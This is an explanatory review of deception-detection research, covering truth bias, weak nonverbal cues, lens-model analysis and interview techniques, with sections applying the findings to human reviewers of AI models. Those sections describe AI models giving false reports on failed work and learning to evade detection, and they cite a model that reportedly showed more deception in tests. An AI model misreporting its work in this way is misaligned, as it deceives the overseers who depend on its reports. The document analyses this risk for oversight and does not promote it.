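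Experiments that vary the share of honest statements support the formula. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Each time, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest statements (an average correlation of 0.61). It made no difference whether the judges talked to the speaker or only watched, or whether they already knew the speaker. The straight line suggests the judges were about equally ready to believe whatever the share was. Judges who adapted to it, as Street's account allows, would have become more sceptical when most statements were lies, and so done better than the formula predicts. But this result counts against Street's account only if the judges could tell how common the lies were.

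### Making judges suspicious

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls that he and Steven McCornack tried in 1990 to make people less trusting by warning them about deception. The warnings reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it, and a 2011 replication found the same. Suspicious judges caught more lies but recognised fewer truths, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

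However, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, cite several studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which it made experts, but not novices, less accurate. They thought distrust might reduce accuracy by making people think more deliberately and so rely more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

To induce distrust without mentioning it, they told some students to squint while watching videos and others to open their eyes wide. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting had lowered trust in strangers' photographs. In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight people deny stealing 100 dollars, half of whom had taken the money. In the second, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips, and some of them received no instruction about their eyes. The students rated how deceptive each speaker seemed, from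 1 to 7:

| | Liars | Truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Experiment 1, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Experiment 2, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Experiment 2, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Experiment 2, no instruction | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both experiments, the squinting students rated the truth-tellers as more deceptive than the liars. This is odd, because if distrust simply made people quicker to suspect a lie, it would raise the ratings of liars and truth-tellers alike. In the first experiment, squinting and wide-eyed students gave almost identical average ratings across all speakers. Opening the eyes wide helped students tell liars from truth-tellers in the first experiment but not in the second.

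Stel and colleagues attributed part of the effect to false cues. In the second experiment, students who mentioned more of these cues, such as averted gaze, tended to rate the speaker as more deceptive. Levine objected that most of these cues are unrelated to lying, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance but not below it. He thought a result so far below chance would require very unusual speakers, since some honest people are awkward and some liars are smooth.

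Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answered that the earlier experiments had studied suspicion, meaning uncertainty about a speaker's motives, while theirs induced distrust, meaning an expectation that the motives are bad. They added that many people have one of the false cues backwards, thinking that liars move their hands more when liars tend to move them less. Of the participants, 27.8% had mentioned hand movements.

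Neither explanation is convincing. In the second experiment, the squinting group showed a gap of two standard deviations, which could hardly come from a subtle cue that about one student in four mentioned. Odd speakers can't fully explain the result either, because all the groups watched the same videos and only the squinting students got them backwards. There were few speakers, and the second experiment had about nine students for each combination of instruction and type of speaker, so somebody should repeat the study on a larger scale before anyone relies on it.

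Both sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest statements. The experiments suggest that suspicion mainly makes people readier to call something a lie, with little sign that it helps them tell lies from truth. That can be worthwhile if lies are common or missing one would do serious harm. But if 99 statements in 100 are honest, replacing the average judge in the earlier table with the suspicious one means doubting 99 more honest statements for every extra lie caught.

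Suspicion is more useful when it leads someone to check. Levine expects careful thought to improve accuracy when judges can compare a statement with known facts, and a survey of fraud supports a similar view. For *In their own words* (2023), Junger, Koning and colleagues asked 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud and attempted fraud. Of the 958 who had seen through an attempt, 69% said they had recognised the fraud and 26% mentioned distrust. People who cited knowledge of fraud were less likely to have been victims, while those who cited distrust were more likely. This suggests that knowing how a particular fraud works protects people better than general wariness does. It doesn't show that distrust makes anyone easier to defraud, because people were explaining themselves after the event.

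### Should reviewers trust an AI by default?

In Levine's view, trust works well when most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion helps when deception is widespread or especially damaging. So before relying on any reason for trusting people, a reviewer needs to check whether it also applies to the AI system.

People rarely lie, largely because the truth usually serves them well enough. A model likewise has little to gain from lying about the boiling point of water. But if its training rewarded answers that looked right, it gains from a false report when its work has gone wrong. A reviewer might find that nearly all of a model's statements are honest and still face a high rate of lies in reports on failed work, where a lie does the most damage. She also can't assume that the next model will lie at the same rate, since GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly showed more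 deception in tests than its predecessor.

The surveys of prolific liars also describe separate people, whereas copies of a model share the same numerical settings and therefore the same disposition. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, ten of whom lie in half their reports while the others never lie. If each employee writes 100 reports, 500 of the 100,000 reports are lies. Now suppose the company instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, with a 1% chance that the model lies in half its reports and a 99% chance that it never lies. The expected number of lies is still 500, but the company will get either none or about 50,000. A policy of trust that works tolerably with a varied workforce is therefore much riskier with a single model.

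Copies of a model do not always behave alike, because their instructions and circumstances differ, and a model may lie only in certain situations. But any copy in such a situation is liable to lie. This shared disposition helps reviewers, because a lie by one copy is evidence about all of them, while catching one dishonest employee reveals much less about her colleagues.

Trusting people is also less risky because many lies come out later. In a 2002 study that Junger and colleagues summarise, Park, Levine and others asked people how they had discovered a lie. Only 14.9% of the lies were discovered as the liar told them, and 39.7% took more than a week. Information from other people exposed 32% and physical evidence 18%. These figures leave out lies that nobody discovered. A model that edits files leaves records, so its lies may be easier to trace than a person's. But a model working alone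 has no friends or colleagues who might reveal the truth, so someone has to look for the evidence. Late discovery can also be a problem in training, because a rater's approval of a false answer may have made similar answers more likely by the time anyone notices.

Fear of the consequences keeps many people honest, but it is unclear whether anything similar restrains a model. Developers can retrain a model or refuse to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Retraining changes a model even if the model doesn't anticipate it, but developers can only train against the deception they detect. Penalizing the deception they detect can also teach a model to deceive in ways that reviewers miss, as with the loan summaries that Smith and colleagues discuss.

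Several of Levine's triggers may also fail to make a reviewer suspicious. A model can write fluently whether or not its statements are true, its text has no shifty manner, and its motives are harder to guess than those of a suspect denying a theft. The remaining triggers are contradictions, conflicts with known facts and warnings from other people. A well-written false report may contain no contradictions, and the reviewer will notice a conflict with the facts only if she already knows them or checks.

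## Why does watching for signs of lying fail?

Most popular signs of lying are nearly useless. Liars don't look away noticeably more than honest people do, yet most people mention the eyes when asked how to recognise a liar. In a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries, people in 51 of them named gaze more often than any other sign.

The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis that Bella DePaulo and colleagues published in 2003. They pooled 120 studies comparing liars with people telling the truth, and examined 158 possible cues to lying in behaviour, voice and wording. Nearly three-quarters of the cues had no reliable connection with lying, and most of the others had a weak one. Liars smiled, blinked and shifted posture about as often as honest people did, but they tended to give fewer details, sound less direct and speak in a slightly higher voice.

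*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, 2011) expresses these results as correlations and compares them with the correlations between the same cues and judges' verdicts. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A negative correlation means that liars, or the people judges take for liars, show less of the cue.

| Cue | Correlation with actual lying | Correlation with judges' suspicion |
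|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Sounding direct | −.30 | −.44 |
| High-pitched voice | .14 | .07 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Fidgeting with an object | −.02 | .49 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

With a correlation of −.20, the average lie is about 0.41 standard deviations less detailed than the average truth. If detail follows a bell curve in both groups, about 66% of honest speakers give more details than the average liar, but so do 50% of liars. A judge who applied the best possible cut-off without mistakes would be right 58% of the time. Detail is one of the better cues. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation with lying was only .09. A judge who made perfect use of a single cue of that strength would be right about 54% of the time, which is also the accuracy people achieve.

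Sporer and Schwandt (2006), in *Paraverbal indicators of deception*, pooled studies of nine features of speech. Liars tended to speak at a higher pitch, take longer to begin their answers, make more speech errors and talk for less time. These four links were reliable when every study counted equally, but only two features were reliable when larger studies were given more weight. Most of the effects also varied between studies. In DePaulo's data, the delay before answering had almost no connection with lying (−.02), so a pause may be a sign of lying in only some kinds of interview.

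### Do judges look for the wrong things?

Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong cues, in which case teaching them the right ones should help a good deal. Or speakers might give away too little for anyone to use. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. In its simplest form, the model is a product of three terms:

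accuracy = validity × consistency × matching

Accuracy is the correlation between actual lying and the judges' verdicts. Validity measures how well the cues, weighted as well as possible, predict who is lying. Consistency measures how well the same cues predict whom the judges will suspect. Matching is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, so it is high when judges give each cue roughly the relative weight it deserves. For lie detection, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* gives these averages:

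.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

If judges weighted the cues perfectly, matching would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If they kept their present weights and applied them with complete consistency, accuracy would reach about .33. In other fields where researchers have used the lens model, the cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of .80. With cues that good, the same judges would reach an accuracy of about .47. The shortage of valid cues therefore limits accuracy more than either the judges' weighting or their inconsistency does.

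Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 rather than measuring it in a study. They divided the accuracy figure by the other two averages, which came from different sets of studies, and assumed that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. If the two are related as strongly as is usual in other fields, matching falls to between .73 and .86. Even then, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to between .24 and .27, so the conclusion still holds.

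This result is odd, given how wrong people are about gaze. Hartwig and Bond's explanation is that people don't know which cues they use. When asked to explain a verdict, they cite the stereotype of the shifty liar, but their verdicts are more closely related to other cues, such as whether the story is plausible and whether the speaker seems ambivalent. Thirty of the 66 cues they examined had a stronger link with suspicion than averted gaze did. This also weakens Stel and colleagues' explanation for their squinting students, since the students may not have based their ratings on the false cues they mentioned.

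The table shows that judges are plainly wrong about some cues. Seeming incompetent attracts more suspicion than any other cue, yet in three studies with 90 speakers it had no connection with lying. Judges may well be right about most cues and still treat an honest person unfairly for being awkward and muddled. More often, though, they are right about whether a cue suggests lying or honesty but give it too much weight.

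Teaching people cues to lying improves their accuracy by only a few points, which may be partly because they already use the available cues about as well as anyone could. Hartwig and Bond suggest that interviewers instead try to make liars and honest people behave more differently.

### Combining the cues

Several weak cues might be useful in combination. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) analyzed 144 samples with more than 9,300 speakers and 26,866 statements. In each sample, researchers had scored two or more cues and fitted an equation that used them to predict which statements were lies. The predictions correlated .52 with actual lying on average. Such an equation tends to do better on the statements used to build it than on new ones, because it picks up chance patterns in the original data. Allowing for this, Hartwig and Bond estimated a correlation of .42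 on new statements, which corresponds to classifying 67.86% of them correctly.

That is well above the 54% that people manage, but it is a calculated figure, since nobody tested all these equations on new lies. The 2011 analysis, which corrected each study separately, had put the correlation at .36, equivalent to about 65%. The equations also have an advantage over human judges, because researchers build them from a large number of statements made in similar situations and already know which are lies. A detective with one suspect doesn't have that data.

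The same analysis found that high stakes didn't make lies easier to detect, which weakens the complaint that laboratory lies are too trivial to count. What Hartwig and Bond call the leakage hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a liar with a lot to lose should feel guilt or fear, and these emotions should show. The average correlation was .55 for highly motivated speakers, .48 for moderately motivated ones and .54 for those with no special motivation. It also didn't differ significantly with strong emotion (.55 with it, .51 without), whether the speaker was a student, or whether the lie was told in an interview. Only 16 samples involved high motivation, but most of these concerned real attempts to cover up a crime. High stakes probably don't help because innocent suspects are afraid too.

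### Are even the weak cues real?

Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that published studies exaggerate even these modest effects. Suppose the true difference between liars and honest people on some cue is 0.2 standard deviations, and many researchers each compare 30 liars with 30 honest people. In groups this small, a difference has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant, and about one study in nine will reach it by luck. If only those studies are published, the published average will be about 0.64, more than three times the true difference. The same selection can make a cue look useful even if it has no connection to lying.

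*Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) summarises the signs of bias that Luke found in studies of cues to lying: researchers have great freedom in how they score a cue, they tend to leave out null results, and they report more significant results than studies of that size should produce. Luke also used simulations to show that a similar body of research could arise even if every cue were worthless. He concluded that nobody can tell from the existing studies whether a given effect is real.

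All the cues could be worthless, but there is probably some real difference between lies and truths. Judges do slightly but reliably better than chance, which would be impossible if lies and truths were identical in every respect they could perceive. Hartwig and Bond also found that lies were equally detectable in published and unpublished studies, and about a quarter of their documents were unpublished. But judges who watch silent video get only 50.5% right, so little of the difference can be visible to them. Brennen and Magnussen want psychologists to give up the search for non-verbal signs of lying. They argue that even if a sign were real, a small average difference between groups would not let a court decide whether a particular witness was lying.

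### Watching passengers at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration tried behavioural cues on a large scale through a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), in which officers watched airport passengers for behaviour that might reveal a terrorist. In 2013 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the available evidence did not show that such behaviour could identify people who threaten aviation, and recommended limiting the programme's funding. Brennen and Magnussen report that programmes of this kind have failed scientific tests. They also describe a fairly realistic border-crossing experiment in which looking for signs of nervousness reduced the detection of smugglers to below chance.

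Better cues would not have made the programme work, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose one passenger in a million is a terrorist, and officers could match the 68% accuracy of Hartwig and Bond's equations for both guilty and innocent passengers. For every million passengers, they would stop about 320,000 innocent people, and they would miss the terrorist about one time in three. Screening can still be worth doing at such odds if the next check is quick and reliable, but that check would still have to pick out one terrorist from about 320,000 innocent people.

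The agency seems to have had the relevant research in its files, because the American Civil Liberties Union has published a copy of *Why do lie-catchers fail?* that carries the agency's stamps. The stamps don't show who read it or when.

### Does listening to the words work better?

The content of a statement is a more promising cue than the speaker's manner. Honest people tend to give more detail, more coherent accounts and fewer contradictions, and training people to assess content improves their lie detection more than training them to read gestures. One of the better verbal cues is what Aldert Vrij's research group calls a complication, an event that makes a story less simple. For example, a traveller might explain that she missed her friend at first because he had gone to another entrance. Liars are thought to leave out complications because they are hard to invent and because liars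 prefer simple stories.

Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, pooled 14 studies, with 2,163 people in the main comparison. Honest people mentioned more complications than liars (by 0.58 standard deviations) and gave more details in total (by 0.45). When interviewers asked for a second account and counted only new information, the gap for complications fell only slightly, to 0.51, while the gap for total details fell to 0.28. Liars gave more stereotyped information, such as having visited a famous market, and more excuses for having little to report.

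An effect of 0.58 is large for this field, but 28% of honest people would still mention fewer complications than the average liar. A judge relying on complications alone would be right about 61% of the time with the best cut-off, and nobody knows in advance what that cut-off is for a given person and story. All 14 studies came from Vrij's laboratory. DePaulo and colleagues had found almost no effect (0.04) for a similar cue that counted only unexpected complications. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that their way of scoring statements might be producing the results. Complications are a promising sign of honesty, but they won't be an established one until other laboratories replicate the results.

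Not all the evidence favours wording over visible behaviour. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis of combined cues, equations that relied more on speech content predicted lying no better than equations that relied more on visible behaviour. But researchers had fitted each equation to its own sample, so an equation could use a gesture that predicted lying in that study but not in others. A judge who can't fit an equation needs cues that work across situations, and wording has the better record of doing so.

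Knowing the right verbal cues doesn't seem to help people much to spot lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 verbal cues more often than honest people, less often, or equally often. On average, their answers matched the research for 5.5 of the 17 cues. For example, 35% thought that liars give less detail and 37% thought that they give more. Each person then judged whether eight accounts of an unpleasant experience, four true and four false, were truthful. The accounts were presented as video, audio or a transcript.

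Participants recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of about 49%, which is no better than guessing. Reading transcripts instead of watching video did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants with more accurate beliefs about how truths and lies differ rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of .14), but they rated lies no differently (.01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", those beliefs were not significantly linked to accuracy, even for truths. Bogaard and colleagues think this is partly because most of the well-supported verbal cues are signs of truth. An account with many of these cues seems honest, but one without them could be a lie or a true account of a dull memory.

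### When the speaker is a text model

A language model that communicates in text has no face, voice or heart rate to observe, so a reviewer can judge only its wording. This probably makes little difference, since people detect lies about as well from transcripts as from video.

For people and AI models alike, if honest and dishonest reports overlap heavily on some feature, reviewers can't use that feature to settle whether a particular report is honest. Luke's warning also applies to models. Anyone who compares enough features of a model's true and false answers will find a few that differ by chance, so reviewers need to test a supposed sign of lying on new answers before relying on it.

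The particular verbal cues are much less likely to carry over to AI models. Detail and complications seem to indicate honesty in people because an honest speaker can draw on memory, while a liar has to make things up and keep track of them. For a model, inventing a setback takes no more effort than leaving it out, and the text it learned from is full of convincing detail, in fiction as well as in honest accounts. A false report of a software test can include file names, timings and a bug that the model supposedly found and fixed. A reviewer who has learned to trust complications might find this report more credible than a brief, honest admission that the test never ran.

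Training may make the problem worse. The right-hand column of the first table in effect lists the qualities that make a speaker believable, with competence at the top. If training rewards answers that merely look right, these qualities will become more common in false answers as well as true ones. People's intuitions fit human liars fairly well, which Hartwig and Bond tentatively attribute to a lifetime of hearing people speak and sometimes finding out whether they had told the truth. Reviewers have no such experience with a new model. In the lens model, if matching fell from .93 to zero, the cues in the wording would not help the judge, however good they were. So reviewers could fail to detect an AI's lies because they look for the wrong things, even though that does not explain why people fail to detect human lies.

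It is also unclear whether valid cues are as scarce in a model's wording as they are in human behaviour. Hartwig and Bond's equations require many statements from similar situations, each known to be a lie or the truth. These are hard to collect from people, but a developer can put thousands of questions to the same model and change one condition at a time. Researchers have already found some differences in wording when an AI lies, and they can also look for signals inside the model, as later sections describe. A computer might therefore detect a model's lies from cues that no reviewer would notice. But the developer first has to verify that the example lies really are lies, which is difficult. Further training can also change how the model writes, so an equation that works on one version needs testing again on the next.

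## Which ways of questioning people expose lies?

When people catch a lie in ordinary life, they usually rely on something other than the liar's behaviour. The students in Park and Levine's 2002 survey mentioned other people's reports, physical evidence, confessions and conflicts with something they already knew. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, by Novotny, Carr and colleagues, reports that only 2.4% of these students had relied on the liar's words and manner alone. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite a pooled analysis of four such surveys, in which 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour.

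People in these surveys describe how they discovered a lie, so their answers may leave out what first made them suspicious. Novotny and colleagues asked one group of students how they had discovered a lie and another group how they had come to suspect one. Only 1.3% of the first group cited the liar's behaviour, compared with 43% of the second. A friend's odd manner may therefore prompt someone to start checking, though nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct. The 82% may also be too high. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020), 70 students answered similar questions and mentioned behaviour more often than outside information, even when describing lies they had detected.

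Sánchez and colleagues had participants fill in a survey every time they thought they had detected a lie, over ten weeks, to avoid relying on old memories. Participants discovered many lies unexpectedly, often through outside information. Those who were already suspicious looked for both clues in behaviour and outside information, but found outside information more useful. Information about the situation also helped in eight experiments that Blair and colleagues published in 2010. Judges who had it as well as the speaker's behaviour were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges who had only the behaviour.

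To get this advantage, an interviewer has to bring in outside information, because asking questions achieves little by itself. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which people are more likely to believe the same answer if they have heard someone question the speaker, but are no more accurate at judging whether it is true.

### Holding back the evidence

Strategic Use of Evidence is an interview method in which the interviewer withholds what he knows until the suspect has committed herself to an account. Suppose that £800 disappears from a desk drawer in a museum office. On the drawer, police find a fingerprint belonging to Clara, a guide who works elsewhere in the building. The interview might go like this:

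1. Before meeting Clara, the interviewer lists innocent ways in which her fingerprint could have got there. She might have borrowed a stapler, for example, or helped to move the desk.
2. He asks her to describe her week in as much detail as she can, and doesn't mention the fingerprint.
3. He asks whether she went into any of the offices, borrowed anything or moved any furniture. These questions close off the innocent explanations, because Clara can't easily bring up a stapler later if she has just said that she borrowed nothing.
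4. He reveals the evidence a little at a time and asks her to explain it.

For the last step, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, describe a grid called the Evidence Framing Matrix. The interviewer can make the source of his evidence sound weak or strong, and can be vague or precise about what it shows. In Clara's case the options might be:

| | Vague | Precise |
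|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We have information that you were near the offices." | "We have information that you opened the desk drawer." |
| Strong source | "Forensic evidence places you in the office." | "Your fingerprint is on the desk drawer." |

He starts at the top left, moves through one of the intermediate options and finishes at the bottom right.

Clara doesn't know about the fingerprint. If she is guilty, admitting that she was in the office would be risky, so she will probably say that she never went there, which contradicts the evidence. If she then changes her story as the evidence comes out, she also contradicts herself, though Li and colleagues note that fewer liars do this because they tend to stick to their first version. If she is innocent and borrowed a stapler, she has little reason to hide it, and her account will fit the fingerprint before she hears about it. But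 if the interviewer had opened with the fingerprint, a guilty Clara could have invented the stapler story. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* similarly warns that disclosing too much evidence early can help deceptive people to be convincing.

In 2006 Hartwig and colleagues tested the method with 82 Swedish police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. The half who had learned the method beforehand judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained half. The trained group did about equally well with liars (85.7%) and honest suspects (85%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Their d′ was about 2.1, against 0.3 for the untrained trainees. With only 41 verdicts in each group, the trained group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%, but even 72% is far better than the usual 54%.

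Later studies support the method, though its effect is probably smaller than published figures suggest. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones did, and that guilty suspects did so more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, list the effect as 1.72 standard deviations, which is very large for this field. But Oleszkiewicz and Watson saw signs that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and they advise considerable caution about the size of some of their results. Publication bias, the problem that Luke raised about cues to lying, often produces this pattern.

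A contradiction does not prove guilt either. Innocent suspects in these experiments sometimes contradicted the evidence, and Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. An honest Clara might have forgotten that she opened the drawer, or the laboratory might have matched the fingerprint to the wrong person.

Li and colleagues tested whether people can learn the method by practising on AI systems that play guilty and innocent suspects. They gave one group of Chinese volunteers instruction and AI practice, gave a second group instruction only, and left a third untrained. The volunteers then interviewed 78 people, some of whom were lying. Both trained groups drew more contradictions from the liars than the untrained group did. The group with AI practice also judged honesty more accurately than the untrained group, but its advantage over the group with instruction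 alone was not robust. An earlier study by the same team reported 87.5% accuracy after training with feedback, against 41.7% without training. The suspects in that study were computer characters that followed simplified rules taken from the theory behind the method, so the result shows that people can learn the theory, but not that real liars behave as it predicts.

### Asking again, and asking partners separately

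Several studies have found that liars are about as consistent from one interview to the next as honest people, though many people expect liars to contradict themselves. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall explained this with the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. It holds that liars prepare one version and try to repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, and some details change because memory is unreliable. An interviewer who takes every discrepancy as a sign of lying will therefore suspect many honest people.

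Interviewers can make repetition harder by asking questions that the liar hasn't prepared for. Someone who falsely claims to have eaten at a restaurant will probably have decided what she ordered, but perhaps not where the kitchen door was. Results have been mixed. In two studies, researchers interviewed liars and honest people three times and found no difference in consistency, even on the unexpected questions. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that these questions were the same in every interview, so they were unexpected only the first time. The interviews also followed one another almost immediately, which gave the liars little time to forget their answers. Asking people to describe where they had been and then draw a map worked better. The liars' maps matched their descriptions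 less closely than the honest people's did.

Interviewers can also put unexpected questions to partners, who may have agreed on a story but can't have agreed on every detail. In 2009 Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people about a lunch that they had either eaten together or made up. When asked unexpected questions, such as about the layout of the restaurant, the lying pairs gave answers that matched less well than the honest pairs' answers. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the participants by comparing the partners' answers, especially their drawings of the restaurant. That figure comes from the best of several measures, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy.

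Masip's group designed an interview that combines several of these ideas. In their original experiment, 24 people committed a mock crime while 24 others carried out four innocent tasks. The guilty participants had to claim they had done the tasks, and could ask the experimenter for details to prepare their alibi. The interviewer then asked 16 questions about the tasks. Half were about central facts, such as which task came first, and half about minor ones, such as how many chairs were in the room. He held a stopwatch and told participants that slow answers could indicate deception. A week later, without warning, participants had to answer the same questions again.

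The liars gave fewer matching answers and more evasive ones, such as "I don't remember". A statistical formula that combined these two signs classified 45 of the 48 suspects correctly. The interviewers, who judged the suspects immediately after questioning them, were right only 54% of the time.

For the 2018 study, Masip and colleagues gave transcripts of these interviews to 475 students and 142 police officers. Those told to count matching answers, evasive answers or both were right between 60% and more than 90% of the time, and did best when they counted both. Those given no instructions were right about 75% of the time. All the readers could compare each suspect's two sets of answers side by side, whereas each interviewer had met a given suspect only once. This suggests that keeping a record of what someone said can help more than questioning them in person.

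But all these tests used the same 48 suspects, and the researchers had chosen the signs because they separated liars from honest people in that group. The instructed judges might do worse with new suspects, particularly ones who know that "I don't remember" will count against them.

### Details that someone can check

Liars need to give details to seem believable, but investigators may check those details. A liar might therefore say that she went for a walk alone rather than that she was in a shop with security cameras. Brennen and Magnussen describe a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons that partly supports this idea. Honest people gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations, but liars did not give more uncheckable details than honest people.

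With a difference of that size, a judge who counted checkable details and used the best possible cut-off would be right about 60% of the time. Most of the studies were too small to be reliable, and the researchers who devised the method co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects.

Checking details seems more useful than counting them. If Clara says she was in a particular shop at three o'clock, the shop's recordings may show whether she was there, which is much better evidence than the number of details she gave. An interviewer can ask directly for details that can be checked, such as who saw her or how she paid. If she can't supply any, that is only weak evidence of lying, because an honest person may also have spent the afternoon alone.

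### What expert questioners achieve

Experienced interrogators have come close to perfect accuracy when they could question people themselves. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), students played a difficult quiz for cash prizes with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. They had a chance to look at the answers while the experimenter was out of the room. In the first experiment, an expert interviewed 33 students and judged all of them correctly. In the second, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about whether anyone had cheated in 97.8% of them.

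*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the first expert asked the students how they had arrived at their correct answers and how someone would cheat. He also told them that he would interview their partner next, and asked what the partner would say. An honest student can answer this last question easily, but a cheat has to guess whether the partner will give her away. The expert threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for the money would be less serious.

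Confessions account for most of the experts' accuracy. In the first experiment only four students had cheated, and all four confessed. In the second, cheating had occurred in 40 cases, and the experts got confessions in 34 of them. Nobody confessed falsely. A person who believed every confession and every denial would therefore have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93.3%. The experts were right in 87. Students who watched recordings of some of these interviews scored 93.6%, about what they would have scored by believing whatever the suspect finally said. The interrogators were evidently good at getting people to tell the truth, but they had few chances to show that they could detect a false denial.

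Vrij and others objected that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, reject this and argue that the conditions that helped the experts are common outside the laboratory: what people say is informative, and the questioner can encourage an honest confession. This is a good defence of active questioning, but it doesn't show that the questioner has to be an expert. Having untrained people interview similar students would help to settle whether expertise is necessary.

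The choice of questions affects how well people detect lies. Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, report six experiments in which they varied the questions. In three, good questions brought both students and experienced judges above 70% accuracy. In two others, some questions made federal investigators, but not students, do worse than chance. In the last, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%, depending on the questions and the judges' experience. Asking poor questions can therefore be worse than asking none, at least when the answers are judged by professionals who interpret them with misplaced confidence or suspicion.

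### Making lies harder to tell

Interviewers can also make the interview more mentally demanding. *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007), by Vrij and colleagues, proposes asking suspects to tell their story in reverse order. Honest people will find this difficult too, but liars should struggle more because they are already using some of their attention to make the story plausible, remember what they have said and keep the truth from slipping out. If the extra load makes them hesitate or leave things out, judges will have better cues.

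*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled studies of this technique and two related ones (encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions) and reported 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2017) objected that this figure mixed human judgements with classifications by statistical formulas. It also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. On its reanalysis, the advantage was much smaller. Vrij's group rejected the criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, but described the improvement as "modest" and said that their critics had reached the same conclusion.

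Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, considered only human judges:

| Judges | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
| Not told which cues to look for | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
| Told which cues to look for | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

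A demanding interview apparently doesn't help judges detect lies if they don't know what to look for. Informed judges do much better, and some training studies report even higher accuracy. In one, American police officers improved from barely above chance to about 90% after eight hours of instruction in judging statements.

Brennen and Magnussen argue that informed judges may do worse in practice, because a judge in an experiment can learn where to set her cut-off as she goes through a dozen statements about the same event, while a detective with one suspect can't. They suggest reanalysing the experiments using only each judge's first verdict, to show how much of the accuracy depends on comparing statements. Mac Giolla and Luke add that researchers have barely studied countermeasures, such as a liar practising her story backwards. Until there are better tests, 76% is best treated as what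 judges might achieve under favourable conditions.

### When pressure produces false confessions

Encouraging people to confess is useful only if innocent people don't confess as well. In Levine's two experiments, none did in the 78 cases without cheating, but a false confession rate of up to about 4% could have produced the same result. The interviews also lasted no more than 18 minutes and the students had little to lose, whereas a police interrogation may go on for hours with a prison sentence at stake.

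Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review the tactics that lead innocent people to confess and which people are most vulnerable to them. By November 2016, false confessions had contributed to 13% of the wrongful convictions in the US National Registry of Exonerations, according to Kassin. The registry includes only wrongful convictions that have been uncovered, so it can't show what share of all confessions are false.

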